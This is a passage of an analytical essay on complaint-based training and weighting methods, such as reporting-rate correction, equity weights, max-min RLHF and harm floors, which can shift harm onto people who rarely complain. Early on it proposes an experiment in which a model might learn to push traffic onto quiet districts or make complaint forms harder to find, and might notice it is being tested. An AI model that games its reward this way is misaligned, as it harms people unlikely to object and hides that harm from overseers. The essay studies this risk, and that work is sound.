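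The scenarios are also relevant to quiet groups because Simhi and colleagues, to make the temptation realistic, described the harm to people as statistically small and hard to trace. Victims rarely complain under those conditions. But the researchers did not write versions in which victims could easily trace the harm, so we cannot tell from the results whether models harm people more readily when nobody is likely to object. Such versions would be simple to add, although a model might recognize the comparison as a test.

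### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how readily a group complains while holding the harm fixed, then retrained an AI system to see whether it treated the group differently. Some come close. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) varied the proportions of two groups in a preference dataset and found that a single reward model served the smaller group poorly, but everyone in the dataset still gave ratings. Aldridge and colleagues trained systems on New York complaints, where reporting rates do differ, but an experimenter cannot set the rates in existing city records.

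The depot example could be turned into such an experiment. Each day, a language model would read a description of districts A and B and divide 100 truck trips between them. A simulator would calculate the harm, which would again grow with the square of traffic, and then draw complaints at random according to reporting rates chosen by the experimenter. The model would see neither the harm nor the rates. Its reward would be a fixed amount for completing the deliveries, minus the number of complaints. Drawing complaints at random is better than having another language model play the residents, because simulated residents who complain less might also seem to suffer less.

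The experimenter would train separate copies of the model under four conditions. The table shows what each copy would do if it completely minimized complaints. The first row assumes that a model with no reason to avoid complaints would split the trips evenly. The experimenter would have to check this assumption.

| Reporting rates in A and B | Trips through A and B | Harm in A | Harm in B | Total harm |
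|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints don't affect the reward | 50 and 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 60 and 40 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.20 and 0.05 | 27 and 73 | 7.4 | 79.3 | 86.8 |
| 0.05 and 0.20 | 86 and 14 | 73.5 | 3.1 | 76.5 |

Two differences in the harm to B would then separate displacement from neglect. Write $H_B$ for that harm, with a subscript for the condition:

$$Q = H_{B,\text{quiet}} - H_{B,\text{equal}}, \qquad D = H_{B,\text{quiet}} - H_{B,\text{uncounted}}.$$

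$Q$ is the extra harm B suffers because its residents complain less, and $D$ is the extra harm B suffers compared with not training on complaints. In the table, $Q$ is about 55 and $D$ about 42, so training has displaced harm onto B. A positive $Q$ with $D$ close to zero would mean that B was neglected, while a positive $D$ with $Q$ close to zero would mean that training moved harm onto B for some reason other than its silence. The last row of the table is a further check, because the harm should move to A when A becomes the quiet district.

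Harm has to be measured from the simulator, not from complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes testing whether a group is overrepresented among reports of harm, and argues that this can reveal discrimination even when nobody knows exactly how people report. But such a test could miss the harm if reporting rates differ fourfold, as in the depot example.

The model should also have honest alternatives, such as spending part of the payment on cleaner trucks, which would reduce harm in both districts, and dishonest ones, such as making the complaint form harder to find. Otherwise the model would have to choose between the districts, and the experiment would overstate how often a real system displaces harm. The experimenter should repeat the training with several models, with and without safety training, and swap the district descriptions between runs in case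 a model already associates one of them with heavy traffic.

The hypothesis would fail for a given model if training greatly reduced complaints but $Q$ stayed near zero, say below 5 units, over many runs. This might happen because the model bought cleaner trucks, or because earlier training, perhaps on written principles, taught it to avoid burdening one district. A near-zero result would be weak evidence against the hypothesis if the model had never sent more trucks through B during training. To rule this out, the experimenter could reward another copy directly for using B and confirm that it learns to do so.

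A second version could test whether the model targets quiet districts. The model would get new districts every day, and the quiet ones would share some sign, such as a complaint form in a language that few residents read. After training, the experimenter would change only that sign. If the model then sent more trucks to districts with the untranslated form, it would have learned to detect who was unlikely to object.

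Researchers could use the same design to test a chatbot that advises people in disputes. In one simulated case, a landlord would hold a $1,000 deposit and owe the tenant $600 of it. The chatbot would write the landlord's letters, and the tenant's rating would affect its reward in some runs but not in others. They would measure harm as the amount by which the repayment fell short of $600. If training made the landlord more satisfied but the shortfall was the same whether or not the tenant's rating counted, that would be evidence against the hypothesis in the setting where many non-users are likely to encounter this kind of harm.

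## Giving more weight to groups that complain less

If training on complaints shifts harm onto people who rarely complain, a developer could try to stop it by giving each of their complaints more weight. Advocacy weighting means giving more weight to a group's complaints or interests because the group has a low reporting rate or no advocate. The term is not established, and it covers methods from different fields. Statisticians use inverse propensity scoring to correct for unequal participation. Economists use equity weights, which give a loss more weight when it falls on poorer people. A recent method for training language models weights raters by their chance of selection for a representative panel.

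Kontokosta and colleagues suggested an informal version in 2017, after their study of heating complaints. They wrote that a high rate of complaints from a neighborhood that usually under-reports may point to a more pressing problem than a similar rate from one that over-reports.

### Dividing complaints by the reporting rate

Let $H_g$ be the harm to group $g$, $r_g$ its reporting rate and $C_g$ the number of complaints it makes. The expected number of complaints is $r_g H_g$, so dividing by the reporting rate recovers the harm:

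$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C_g}{r_g}\right] = H_g.$$

A system that minimizes the sum of $C_g/r_g$ over all groups therefore minimizes expected total harm, although it never observes harm directly. Each complaint from group $g$ has a weight of $1/r_g$, which at the depot is 1/0.20 = 5 for district A and 1/0.05 = 20 for district B.

| Route | Complaints | Weight | Weighted complaints | Total harm |
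|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trip through A | 20 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Every trip through B | 7.5 | 20 | 150 | 150 |

The program now keeps every truck in A, the less harmful route. In the version where harm grows with the square of traffic, the same weights produce the least harmful split, with 60 trips through A and 40 through B.

These weights do not favor B's residents for complaining less. If a trip did only 0.8 units of harm in B, the route through B would score 80 and the program would choose it, as it should if the aim is to minimize harm.

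### Errors in the estimated rates

A developer has to use an estimate, $\hat r_g$, in place of the true reporting rate. The expected score is then

$$\sum_g \frac{r_g}{\hat r_g}\, H_g,$$

so overestimating a group's reporting rate makes its harm count for too little. If the developer estimates B's rate as 0.10 instead of 0.05, the weight on B's complaints falls from 20 to 10. The route through B scores 75, the route through A still scores 100, and every truck goes through B, just as it would with no correction.

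If A's rate is correct, the program makes the right choice only when its estimate for B is below 0.075, or 1.5 times B's true rate. That factor equals the ratio of the harm a trip does in B to the harm it does in A. The closer the two harms are, the more accurate the estimate must be for the program to choose correctly.

The error does less damage when harm grows with the square of traffic. If B's rate is estimated as 0.10, the program sends 43 trips through A and 57 through B. Total harm is then 12% above the minimum, compared with 45% without weights, so even a poor correction removes most of the extra harm.

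Underestimating the rate causes the opposite mistake. If a trip does 0.8 units of harm in B and the developer estimates B's rate as 0.025, the route through B scores 160. The trucks stay in A, where they do 100 units of harm instead of the 80 they would do in B, because the program gives A's complaints too little weight relative to B's. Errors of this size are realistic. In the tree data that Liu and colleagues analyzed, how far Manhattan led Queens depended heavily on the statistical model.

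Aldridge and colleagues propose such a correction for their complaint-sorting system. They would estimate each neighborhood's problems by dividing its number of complaints by its estimated readiness to report, then reward the system for escalating equal shares of those problems in richer and poorer neighborhoods. But their formula for readiness is one minus the share of complaints that duplicate an earlier one, so more duplicates lower the estimate. They cite a method by Liu and colleagues as the basis for this formula, but that method treats duplicates as a sign that people report readily.

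The difference is large in the earlier example of two districts, each with 10 known problems, where the east made 30 reports about them and the west made 15. Liu and colleagues' method put the true totals at 15 problems in the east and 30 in the west. The formula from Aldridge and colleagues gives 90 and 22.5, so it would direct even more help to the district that already reports more. Elsewhere, Aldridge and colleagues call the correction the highest-priority extension of their work, so their main result, near-equal treatment of income groups with a 4 to 7% loss of throughput, does not seem to test it.

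Where duplicate reports are scarce, Aldridge and colleagues would predict how readily people report problems from income, education, English proficiency and renting. A model built for one city could fail in another, because richer neighborhoods reported faster in New York but more slowly in Chicago.

### Groups that never complain

If B's residents never complain, the route through B produces no complaints, and zero multiplied by any finite weight is still zero. The program therefore still sends every truck through B. Dividing the number of complaints by the residents' reporting rate does not help either, because that rate is zero and division by zero is undefined.

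Developers may also limit the correction for groups that complain very rarely. Aldridge and colleagues use the raw complaint count when estimated readiness to complain is below 0.05, because small estimates are unreliable and would inflate the result. The correction would multiply complaints by almost 20 in a neighborhood just above that threshold but leave them unchanged in one just below it.

To direct help to places that file no complaints, a system has to use other information. The flood model of Agostini and colleagues uses reports from neighboring census tracts, so it can recommend inspecting a tract that has reported nothing. When the researchers had it choose 100 such tracts, the inspections would have served nonwhite residents, poor residents, renters and people without a high school degree roughly in proportion to their numbers in all the tracts without reports. A version that assumed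 equal reporting rates everywhere was less proportionate. Another statistical method was about as proportionate as the original model, but it chose tracts almost at random and so was poor at finding floods.

### Large weights and small numbers

Weighting also magnifies random variation in complaints. Suppose complaints at the depot arrive at random, with the averages in the table. If the manager tried each route for one day and compared the weighted totals, B would look less harmful about one time in five, although it does 50% more harm. With ten days on each route, the chance of this mistake would fall below 1%.

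Quieter groups need much longer trials. If B's residents made only 0.002 complaints per unit of harm, each complaint would be weighted by 500. The 150 units of harm would produce an average of 0.3 complaints a day. On about three days in four nobody would complain and the route would seem harmless, but a single complaint on another day would count as 500 units of harm.

Pollsters face the same difficulty when they have few respondents from some group. Miller (2016), in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*, quotes a report about a 19-year-old panelist in a US election poll of about 3,000 people who counted for up to 30 times as much as the average respondent, enough to move Donald Trump's margin by a point. The Los Angeles Times, which cosponsored the poll, replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*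 (2016) that the weighting did not fully explain why the poll's results differed from others.

Capping the weights reduces the noise but also removes part of the correction. With a cap of 12, the route through B would score 90 and get every truck. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same problem in systems that recommend products, where inverse propensity weights add variance and work well only if the propensities are accurate. Accurate propensities remain hard to set.

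### When silence may mean satisfaction

Weighting has had mixed results with reward models. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tested it on signals such as copying an answer, which only some satisfied users give. The researchers took three public datasets that record people's judgments of answers and simulated which positive judgments a developer would see. They then trained reward models on this incomplete feedback. The table shows how much of the variation in people's true judgments each model explained.

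| Dataset | No correction | Inverse propensity scoring | The researchers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 6% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 59% | 79% |

Inverse propensity scoring did little because it still treated an answer that nobody copied as bad. The researchers' method instead estimates two probabilities for each answer: that the user liked it, and that the user would copy it if they liked it. If these are 60% and 50%, there is still a 43% chance that the user liked an answer they did not copy, and training takes that into account.

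But the copying data show only the product of the two probabilities, here 30%. The product would be the same if users liked 50% of such answers and reacted to 60% of the ones they liked. Complaint counts are ambiguous in the same way. The researchers prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but a developer with real users could not easily check those estimates.

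### Changing complaints to change the weights

People who know about the weights can exploit them. With a weight of 20, a false complaint from B counts four times as much as one from A. In the case where B is the less harmful route, with a score of 80, two false complaints a day would raise its score to 120 and send the trucks through A. Anyone who could pass for a resident of B could file them.

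A group can also gain by complaining less. If a city estimates reporting rates from duplicates, residents of the eastern district could agree to file 5 further reports instead of 20. Their estimated reporting rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.025 a day, and the estimated number of problems in the district would double from 15 to 30. A company responsible for damage in the west could do the reverse by filing 15 false duplicates, which would raise the district's estimated rate to 0.1 and halve its estimated number of problems. This would probably be easier for the company, because it can act alone while the residents would have to organize.

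Raters can also manipulate training. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for combining diverse raters' preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can get a better result by misreporting preferences. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, that rater disagrees with everyone else and gets their way by exaggerating a preference about something none of the raters cares about.

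With $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between two fixed options, and both can lead to terrible outcomes for most people.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately, take the median for each feature, and then choose a policy using cautious estimates. Under some assumptions, raters gain little by lying. But a median can also ignore an honest minority. If four raters see no harm in an answer and a fifth reports 10 units of harm, the mean is 2 and the median is 0. Guarding against exaggeration in this way can therefore remove the objections that advocacy weighting is meant to amplify.

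Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a limiting case in which RLHF becomes strategyproof because raters can express only which answer they prefer, not how strongly. That restriction would also hide the difference between a serious injury and a slight annoyance.

Scarcity partly determines how much a planner loses by trusting people's reports. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) models requests for resources, not complaints. The model's planner lost the most by assuming people were honest when resources were moderately scarce, because people then had the most to gain from misreporting. A city that can answer many but not all complaints may be in a similar position.

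### Panels that match a population

A developer who knows the raters' backgrounds can weight the raters to match a population without estimating how often anyone complains. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this with the PRISM dataset in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition is the random selection of citizens for a public role, such as a seat in a citizens' assembly.

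The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on the US adult population. From 1,394 raters, they could form panels of up to 145 people that met every quota to within 10% of its target. They then constructed a lottery over such panels that makes the smallest chance of selection for any rater as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

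The lottery gives each rater $i$ a selection probability $\pi_i$. If 80 of 100 raters are graduates and a panel of ten needs five graduates, each graduate has a 6.25% chance of selection and each nongraduate a 25% chance. Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" draws one panel and trains only on its members' ratings. The "soft panel" keeps everyone's ratings and minimizes

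$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i,$$

where $k$ is the panel size and $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons. Each nongraduate in the example would count for four times as much as each graduate. Sana and colleagues prove that this weighted loss equals the average hard-panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

They compared both methods with training on every rater equally per comparison, training on PRISM's own US sample, and no training at all. They judged the results by 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers. The table shows how many of the other four models each one outranked on average, using Llama-3.1-8B.

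| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Models outranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 1.49 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |

The order was the same for two smaller models. In direct comparisons, the hard panel beat unweighted training 61.8% of the time. The soft panel, which is the version that uses weights, beat it only 52.0% of the time, which is weak evidence that weighting helps much. Even this small gain may have another cause, because the soft panel also stopped raters who supplied many comparisons from counting for more.

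It is difficult to attribute the hard panel's larger advantage to representation, since the soft panel has the same target on average. Sana and colleagues drew only one hard panel, which may have done well by chance. The hard-panel model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, while the model trained on everyone went through each one about twice. Shorter training did not change the ranking, but it still used each of the hard panel's comparisons about 12 times.

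The panels were also only roughly representative. The quotas described US adults, but only 56 of the 145 panelists took part from the United States. The quotas applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right share of older people and of Black people but no older Black people. GPT-5.2's rankings measure agreement with a set of public principles, not whether any group suffered less harm. A lottery also cannot select people who are not in the pool, so it leaves them out just as weighting leaves out a group with no complaints, whatever finite weight that group is given.

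### Comparing each group with its own past

Personalized training addresses a different imbalance. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with their average. The "group" in the name is this group of answers. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead compare each score with the past scores for users who have similar preferences:

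$$\tilde A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

Here $R$ is an answer's score, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of past scores for preference group $p$. A score of 0.5 counts as good for a group that usually gets 0.3 but bad for one that usually gets 0.8. In a test of predicting which movie a person would choose next, the method raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. The method brought no gain when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

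This puts the groups' scores on a common scale, but it does not give more weight to groups that give little feedback. It can also hide lasting harm. If a system has always treated a group badly, the group's average score will be low, and equally bad treatment in the future will look normal.

### Equity weights in public policy

Economists have long debated whether a government should count all losses equally when it compares policies. Under guidance that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in 2023, agencies could multiply the gains and losses of each income group $i$ by

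$$w_i = \left(\frac{y_i}{y_{\text{med}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon},$$

where $y_i$ is the group's median income, $y_{\text{med}}$ is the median for the whole population, and $\varepsilon$ determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a $100 loss counts as $200 for a group with half the median income and $50 for a group with twice the median. At $\varepsilon = 0$, a dollar counts the same for everyone.

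The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends such weights by arguing that a dollar is worth less to someone with a higher income, so an unweighted analysis understates what poorer people lose. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, objects that the guidance turned a test of economic efficiency into a means of redistribution. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the experts who reviewed the draft thought its changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised.

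The US government rescinded the guidance in early 2025 and, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) notes, reinstated the 2003 version. Britain has moved the other way. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) includes distributional effects in a project's social value, and Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* says the book gives stronger guidance to use distributional weights where relevant.

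Such weights can also favor the wrong people if the benefits end up with someone else. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) introduces a study of how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, a better bus service in a poor district could raise rents there, so that landlords gain much of the benefit that was credited to their tenants.

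### Correcting a measurement or favoring the worse off

Dividing complaints by the reporting rate and giving priority to poorer people can lead to different decisions. In the case where a trip does 1 unit of harm in A and 0.8 in B, suppose A's residents have the median income and B's have half that.

| What the program minimizes | Score for A | Score for B | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20 | 4 | B |
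| Complaints divided by the reporting rate | 100 | 80 | B |
| The same, with harm in B counted double | 100 | 160 | A |

The corrected count sends the trucks through B because that route is less harmful. The equity weight keeps them in A, which causes 20 more units of harm.

Whether that is reasonable depends on what the units measure. If they are dollars, doubling them may correct the measurement, because a dollar matters more to poorer people. If they already measure how much people suffer, doubling them counts poverty twice, unless the same suffering matters more when it falls on someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

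Correcting for reporting rates counts a unit of harm equally wherever it falls, so anyone who wants to reduce total harm has a reason to accept it. The practical objection is that the rates are hard to estimate and easy to manipulate. A resident of A may also object in principle that their complaint counts for a quarter as much as one from across the road. If complaints are only measurements, this is no more unfair than adjusting a thermometer that reads too high. But unequal weights are harder to defend if complaining is also a way to take part in a public decision, as voting is.

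Differences within a group strengthen this objection, because the weight reflects only the group's average. The weighting would count only a quarter of the harm to a household in A that makes 0.05 complaints per unit of harm, and four times the harm to a household in B that makes 0.20. A program that could choose between streets might then move trucks onto the streets in A where residents rarely complain, even though A complains more overall.

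Giving priority to the worse off does not require knowing who complains. Poorer people are often less able to move away, insulate their homes or pay for treatment, and the plan with the least total harm may still put every burden on them. The objection is that giving them priority means accepting more total harm, and someone has to decide how much more. A government might help poor people at lower cost through taxes and benefits, but a depot manager cannot, and B's residents may never receive the money.

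Income is also a poor substitute for the reporting rate. Equity weights would reduce the influence of complaints from Chicago's richer neighborhoods, even though those neighborhoods already reported more slowly. Equity weights applied to complaints instead of measured harm would also still leave out poor people who never complain.

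## Setting limits on the harm any person or group may bear

Weights change how much a group's harm counts, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh that harm. A harm floor is a limit below which no person's or group's welfare may fall, however much others gain. A related rule, max-min, selects the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

At the depot, a floor on welfare is a cap on harm. In the version where harm grows with the square of traffic, the program that minimizes complaints sends 73 trips through B and does 79 units of harm there. If the manager measures harm directly and caps it at 37.5 units in each district, the program splits the trips evenly, and total harm falls from 87 to 62.5, close to the minimum of 60. Max-min would send 55 trips through A and 45 through B, with about 30 units of harm in each. Max-min exceeds the minimum total by more in the linear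 version, where it does 60 units of harm in each district, 120 in total, while sending every truck through A would do only 100.

Both rules depend on measuring the harm in B. If the manager estimated harm from complaints and assumed that everyone reported at A's rate, the 79 units in B would look like 20, well under the cap.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* proposed applying max-min to human feedback in 2024. The method first sorts raters by what they prefer. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model on its own raters, and repeats this until the groups settle. The language model $\pi$ then has the objective

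$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_u R_u(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],$$

where $R_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives its answers. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the language model to raise it. *MPO* (2025) relates this to training on a weighted sum of the groups' scores, with the weights chosen to make the sum as small as possible. All the weight therefore goes to whichever group is currently worst off.

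In the main test, GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table shows how often the second group in each pair, the minority in the uneven datasets, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Pair | One reward model, 10 to 1 majority | One reward model, equal groups | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 52% | 60% |
| Second | 46% | 54% | 56% |
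| Third | 45% | 53% | 56% |

The gain over the first column is large, but the max-min models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, which would make the second column the fairer comparison. The gain over that column is 2 to 8 points on a test of only 50 prompts, and could partly be chance.

Identifying the worst-off group is also hard. Comparisons between answers show how much better one is than another, but not how well off the group is overall. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model would make that group look better off without changing any of the model's predictions. Developers need a further assumption to make the groups' scores comparable, and that assumption can determine whom the method helps.

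### When the worst-off group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, AAAI 2026) tested max-min training on uneven datasets. It repeated an experiment from the 2024 paper in which a model writes movie reviews for a majority that likes positive reviews and a minority that likes short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

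Each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings. The bound on the model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of ratings, so a group that supplied 100 of 10,000 ratings has a bound about ten times as wide as that of a model trained on all of them. Max-min training may then optimize heavily for a score that poorly reflects what the minority wants.

Their remedy is to use everyone's ratings to learn what the groups have in common. They model group $u$'s preferences as $\theta_u = B w_u$, where the matrix $B$ describes a few traits that people may care about and $w_u$ gives the importance of each trait to that group. All the ratings help to estimate $B$, which leaves only the few weights in $w_u$ to estimate from the minority's own ratings.

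Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on movie reviews and school math problems. This time the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave a weight of 70% to positive reviews and 30% to short ones. In math, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, but both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The table shows the minority's average score. A max-min model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math.

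| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Math, max-min | Math, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, and at 5% it roughly doubled the minority's math score. Once the minority supplied 15%, sharing did worse in math than plain max-min. Every result was well below what was possible with the true preferences. The test conditions were also favorable to sharing, because Mukherjee and colleagues gave the two groups a trait in common. A minority that objects to something nobody else minds would gain less from other people's ratings.

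A developer can avoid some conflicts by giving different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves guarantees for such a system that hold for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the welfare that the best single policy for that group would have given it, compared with 78% under a method that ignored groups. But the developer must name the groups in advance, and needs more data as the smallest group shrinks.

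They also show that any such promise is limited, because comparisons carry little information about how strongly people feel, especially people who nearly always pick the answer they like better. If people choose their favorite answer over one they find worthless 99.3% of the time, one comparison per user cannot guarantee a group more than about 39% of its best achievable welfare. Personalized answers also do nothing for non-users. A landlord and a tenant can each get the letter they want from a chatbot, but the landlord's letter still affects the tenant.

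### Pooled ratings and the randomly drawn rater

Wojtowicz and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much each rater gains or loses from a trained model, and to set floors on those amounts. They assume that a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of a fixed list of numerical features, which might include the answer's length, warmth and caution. Person $n$'s weights, $\theta_n$, represent how much each feature matters to them.

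For a choice $z$ between two answers, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in their features and $p_z$ the probability that the model gives the first one. Person $n$'s welfare, compared with tossing a coin between the answers, is then

$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

The list of numbers $\psi$, called the model's impact, contains everything about the model that affects anyone's welfare. The possible impacts form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Finding the model with the highest average welfare is therefore a linear optimization problem, even though welfare depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way.

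Their result about ordinary RLHF follows in two steps. Suppose a developer pools everyone's ratings and fits one reward model to them in the usual way. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of ratings that favor the first answer. The fit stops improving when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_z - p_z)\,\alpha_z\big] = 0.$$

This lets us replace $p_z$ with $\mu_z$ in the formula for the impact, which gives $\psi = \mathbb{E}[(\mu_z - \frac12)\alpha_z]$. A system that draws a rater at random for each query and gives the answer that rater would choose has the same impact. The trained model can disagree with the raters on some queries as long as it matches them on average in each feature, because under the linear assumption nothing else affects welfare.

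So a group that supplies 5% of the ratings fares as if it decided 5% of the queries, and someone who supplies no ratings fares as if they decided none. The proof assumes that the model faces the same mix of queries in training and in use, and that it gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. Stronger optimization leaves a minority with less than its share, as in the earlier example where an 80% majority got its way 98% of the time.

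Drawing raters at random also doesn't account for how much each of them cares. In data on four kinds of choices, giving every rater an equal chance of being drawn lost between 16% (for kidney allocation) and 42% (for dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare) of the greatest achievable welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

### Why a floor amounts to extra weight

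To protect individuals, Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize average welfare subject to a floor $b_n$ for each person:

$$\max_\psi \sum_n w_n\, \theta_n \cdot \psi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b_n \text{ for every } n.$$

They prove that the solution also maximizes welfare without floors if person $n$'s weight rises from $w_n$ to $w_n + \eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ can be positive only for someone whose welfare is exactly at the floor. These extra weights follow from the floors, whereas weights based on reporting rates have to be set in advance.

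Suppose an AI system manages an apartment building where Ana and Ben live. Each day it makes two decisions. Keeping the rooftop bar open late instead of closing it early raises Ana's welfare by 10 units and lowers Ben's by 8. Turning on the heating raises Ana's welfare by 6 units and Ben's by 4. The table gives their welfare compared with tossing a coin for each decision. The heating is always on, so only the bar's hours differ.

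| Rule | Bar open late | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 100% of days | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Pooled ratings, 90% from Ana | 90% | 7 | −1.2 | 5.8 |
| Pooled ratings, half from each | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Greatest total with a floor of 0 | 75% | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Max-min | 44% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The floor has the same effect as raising Ben's weight from 1 to 1.25, since his loss of 8 then counts as 10 and cancels Ana's gain. The extra 0.25 is also the amount the total falls for each unit his floor rises, so raising the floor from −2 to 0 lowers the total by 0.5. In general, this rate stays the same or increases as the floor rises.

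A developer could not drop the floor and rely on the weight alone. At a weight of exactly 1.25, staying open late and closing early score the same, so the weight does not determine how often the bar stays open late. At 1.24 it would stay open late every day, and at 1.26 it never would. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, about dividing a budget for human feedback among groups. The division with the highest average can fail minimum standards that another division of the same budget would meet. Some weights always make at least one of the best-scoring divisions meet the standards, but others with the same score may not.

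Floors also give people a reason to misreport. If Ben said the heating was worth only 2 units to him, the system would open the bar late on 62.5% of days to keep his apparent welfare at zero, while his true welfare would be 1.

### Floors for 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to the Community Alignment dataset. They used the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 choices, described the answers by 15 features, and estimated how much weight each annotator gave each feature. They then calculated what different rules would do for each annotator, without training a chatbot.

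The rule with the greatest average welfare, pooled ratings, and a random choice of rater each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. The paper charts this reduction but gives no single figure for it. Most of the reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were binding, and everyone else would have been better off if those people had not been in the data. A company that reported only its raters' average welfare would therefore have an incentive to leave out the people who most needed a floor.

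The floors apply to estimated welfare. The linear utilities correctly predicted about 75% of choices the model had not seen. Adding squared features raised this to 77% but made the predicted probabilities less accurate. If the more complex utilities were correct, maximizing average welfare with the linear ones would reduce it by about 4%. Linearity therefore seems a tolerable approximation here. However, these results do not test whether the 15 features omit something that matters to people, and a floor cannot protect someone from a harm that none of the features describes.

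The method also compares welfare between people poorly. It infers how much people care from how consistently they choose, so a decisive person's preferences count for more than a hesitant person's, even if both would suffer equally. A floor at zero largely avoids this problem, because rescaling all of someone's weights by the same positive number does not change whether their welfare is above or below zero. Max-min and average welfare both depend on the scale.

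But a floor of zero can be low. It means a person does as well as they would if a coin toss chose between the two available answers, and both might be bad for them. If a chatbot drafted only two letters and both falsely accused a tenant, the tenant could meet the floor with either.

### People who have no floor

This method sets each person's floor using an estimate of what that person values, which comes from their own choices. Max-min training likewise considers only groups that have a reward model. If Ben had never rated anything, the pool would contain only Ana, and the bar would open late every day under every rule in the table, even if the noise harmed him by 80 units instead of 8. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to serve people with diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. Anyone who promises that nobody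 will fall below a floor must also state whose preferences were counted.

Capping harm for some people can make things worse for people who have no cap. Suppose the depot caps harm at 20 units in each of districts A and B, and trucks can also take a longer route through a third district, C, where nobody measures harm. The caps allow at most 44 trips through A and 36 through B, so the other 20 would have to go through C, even if fuel costs had previously kept every truck out of it.

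A limit on a physical quantity can protect people whose preferences nobody knows. A noise limit that applies outside every house covers residents who never complain, including small children, as long as someone checks the noise at their houses too. Such a limit works less well for a chatbot's advice about a third person, because no instrument measures the harm to that person.

### Who sets the floors, and what if they conflict

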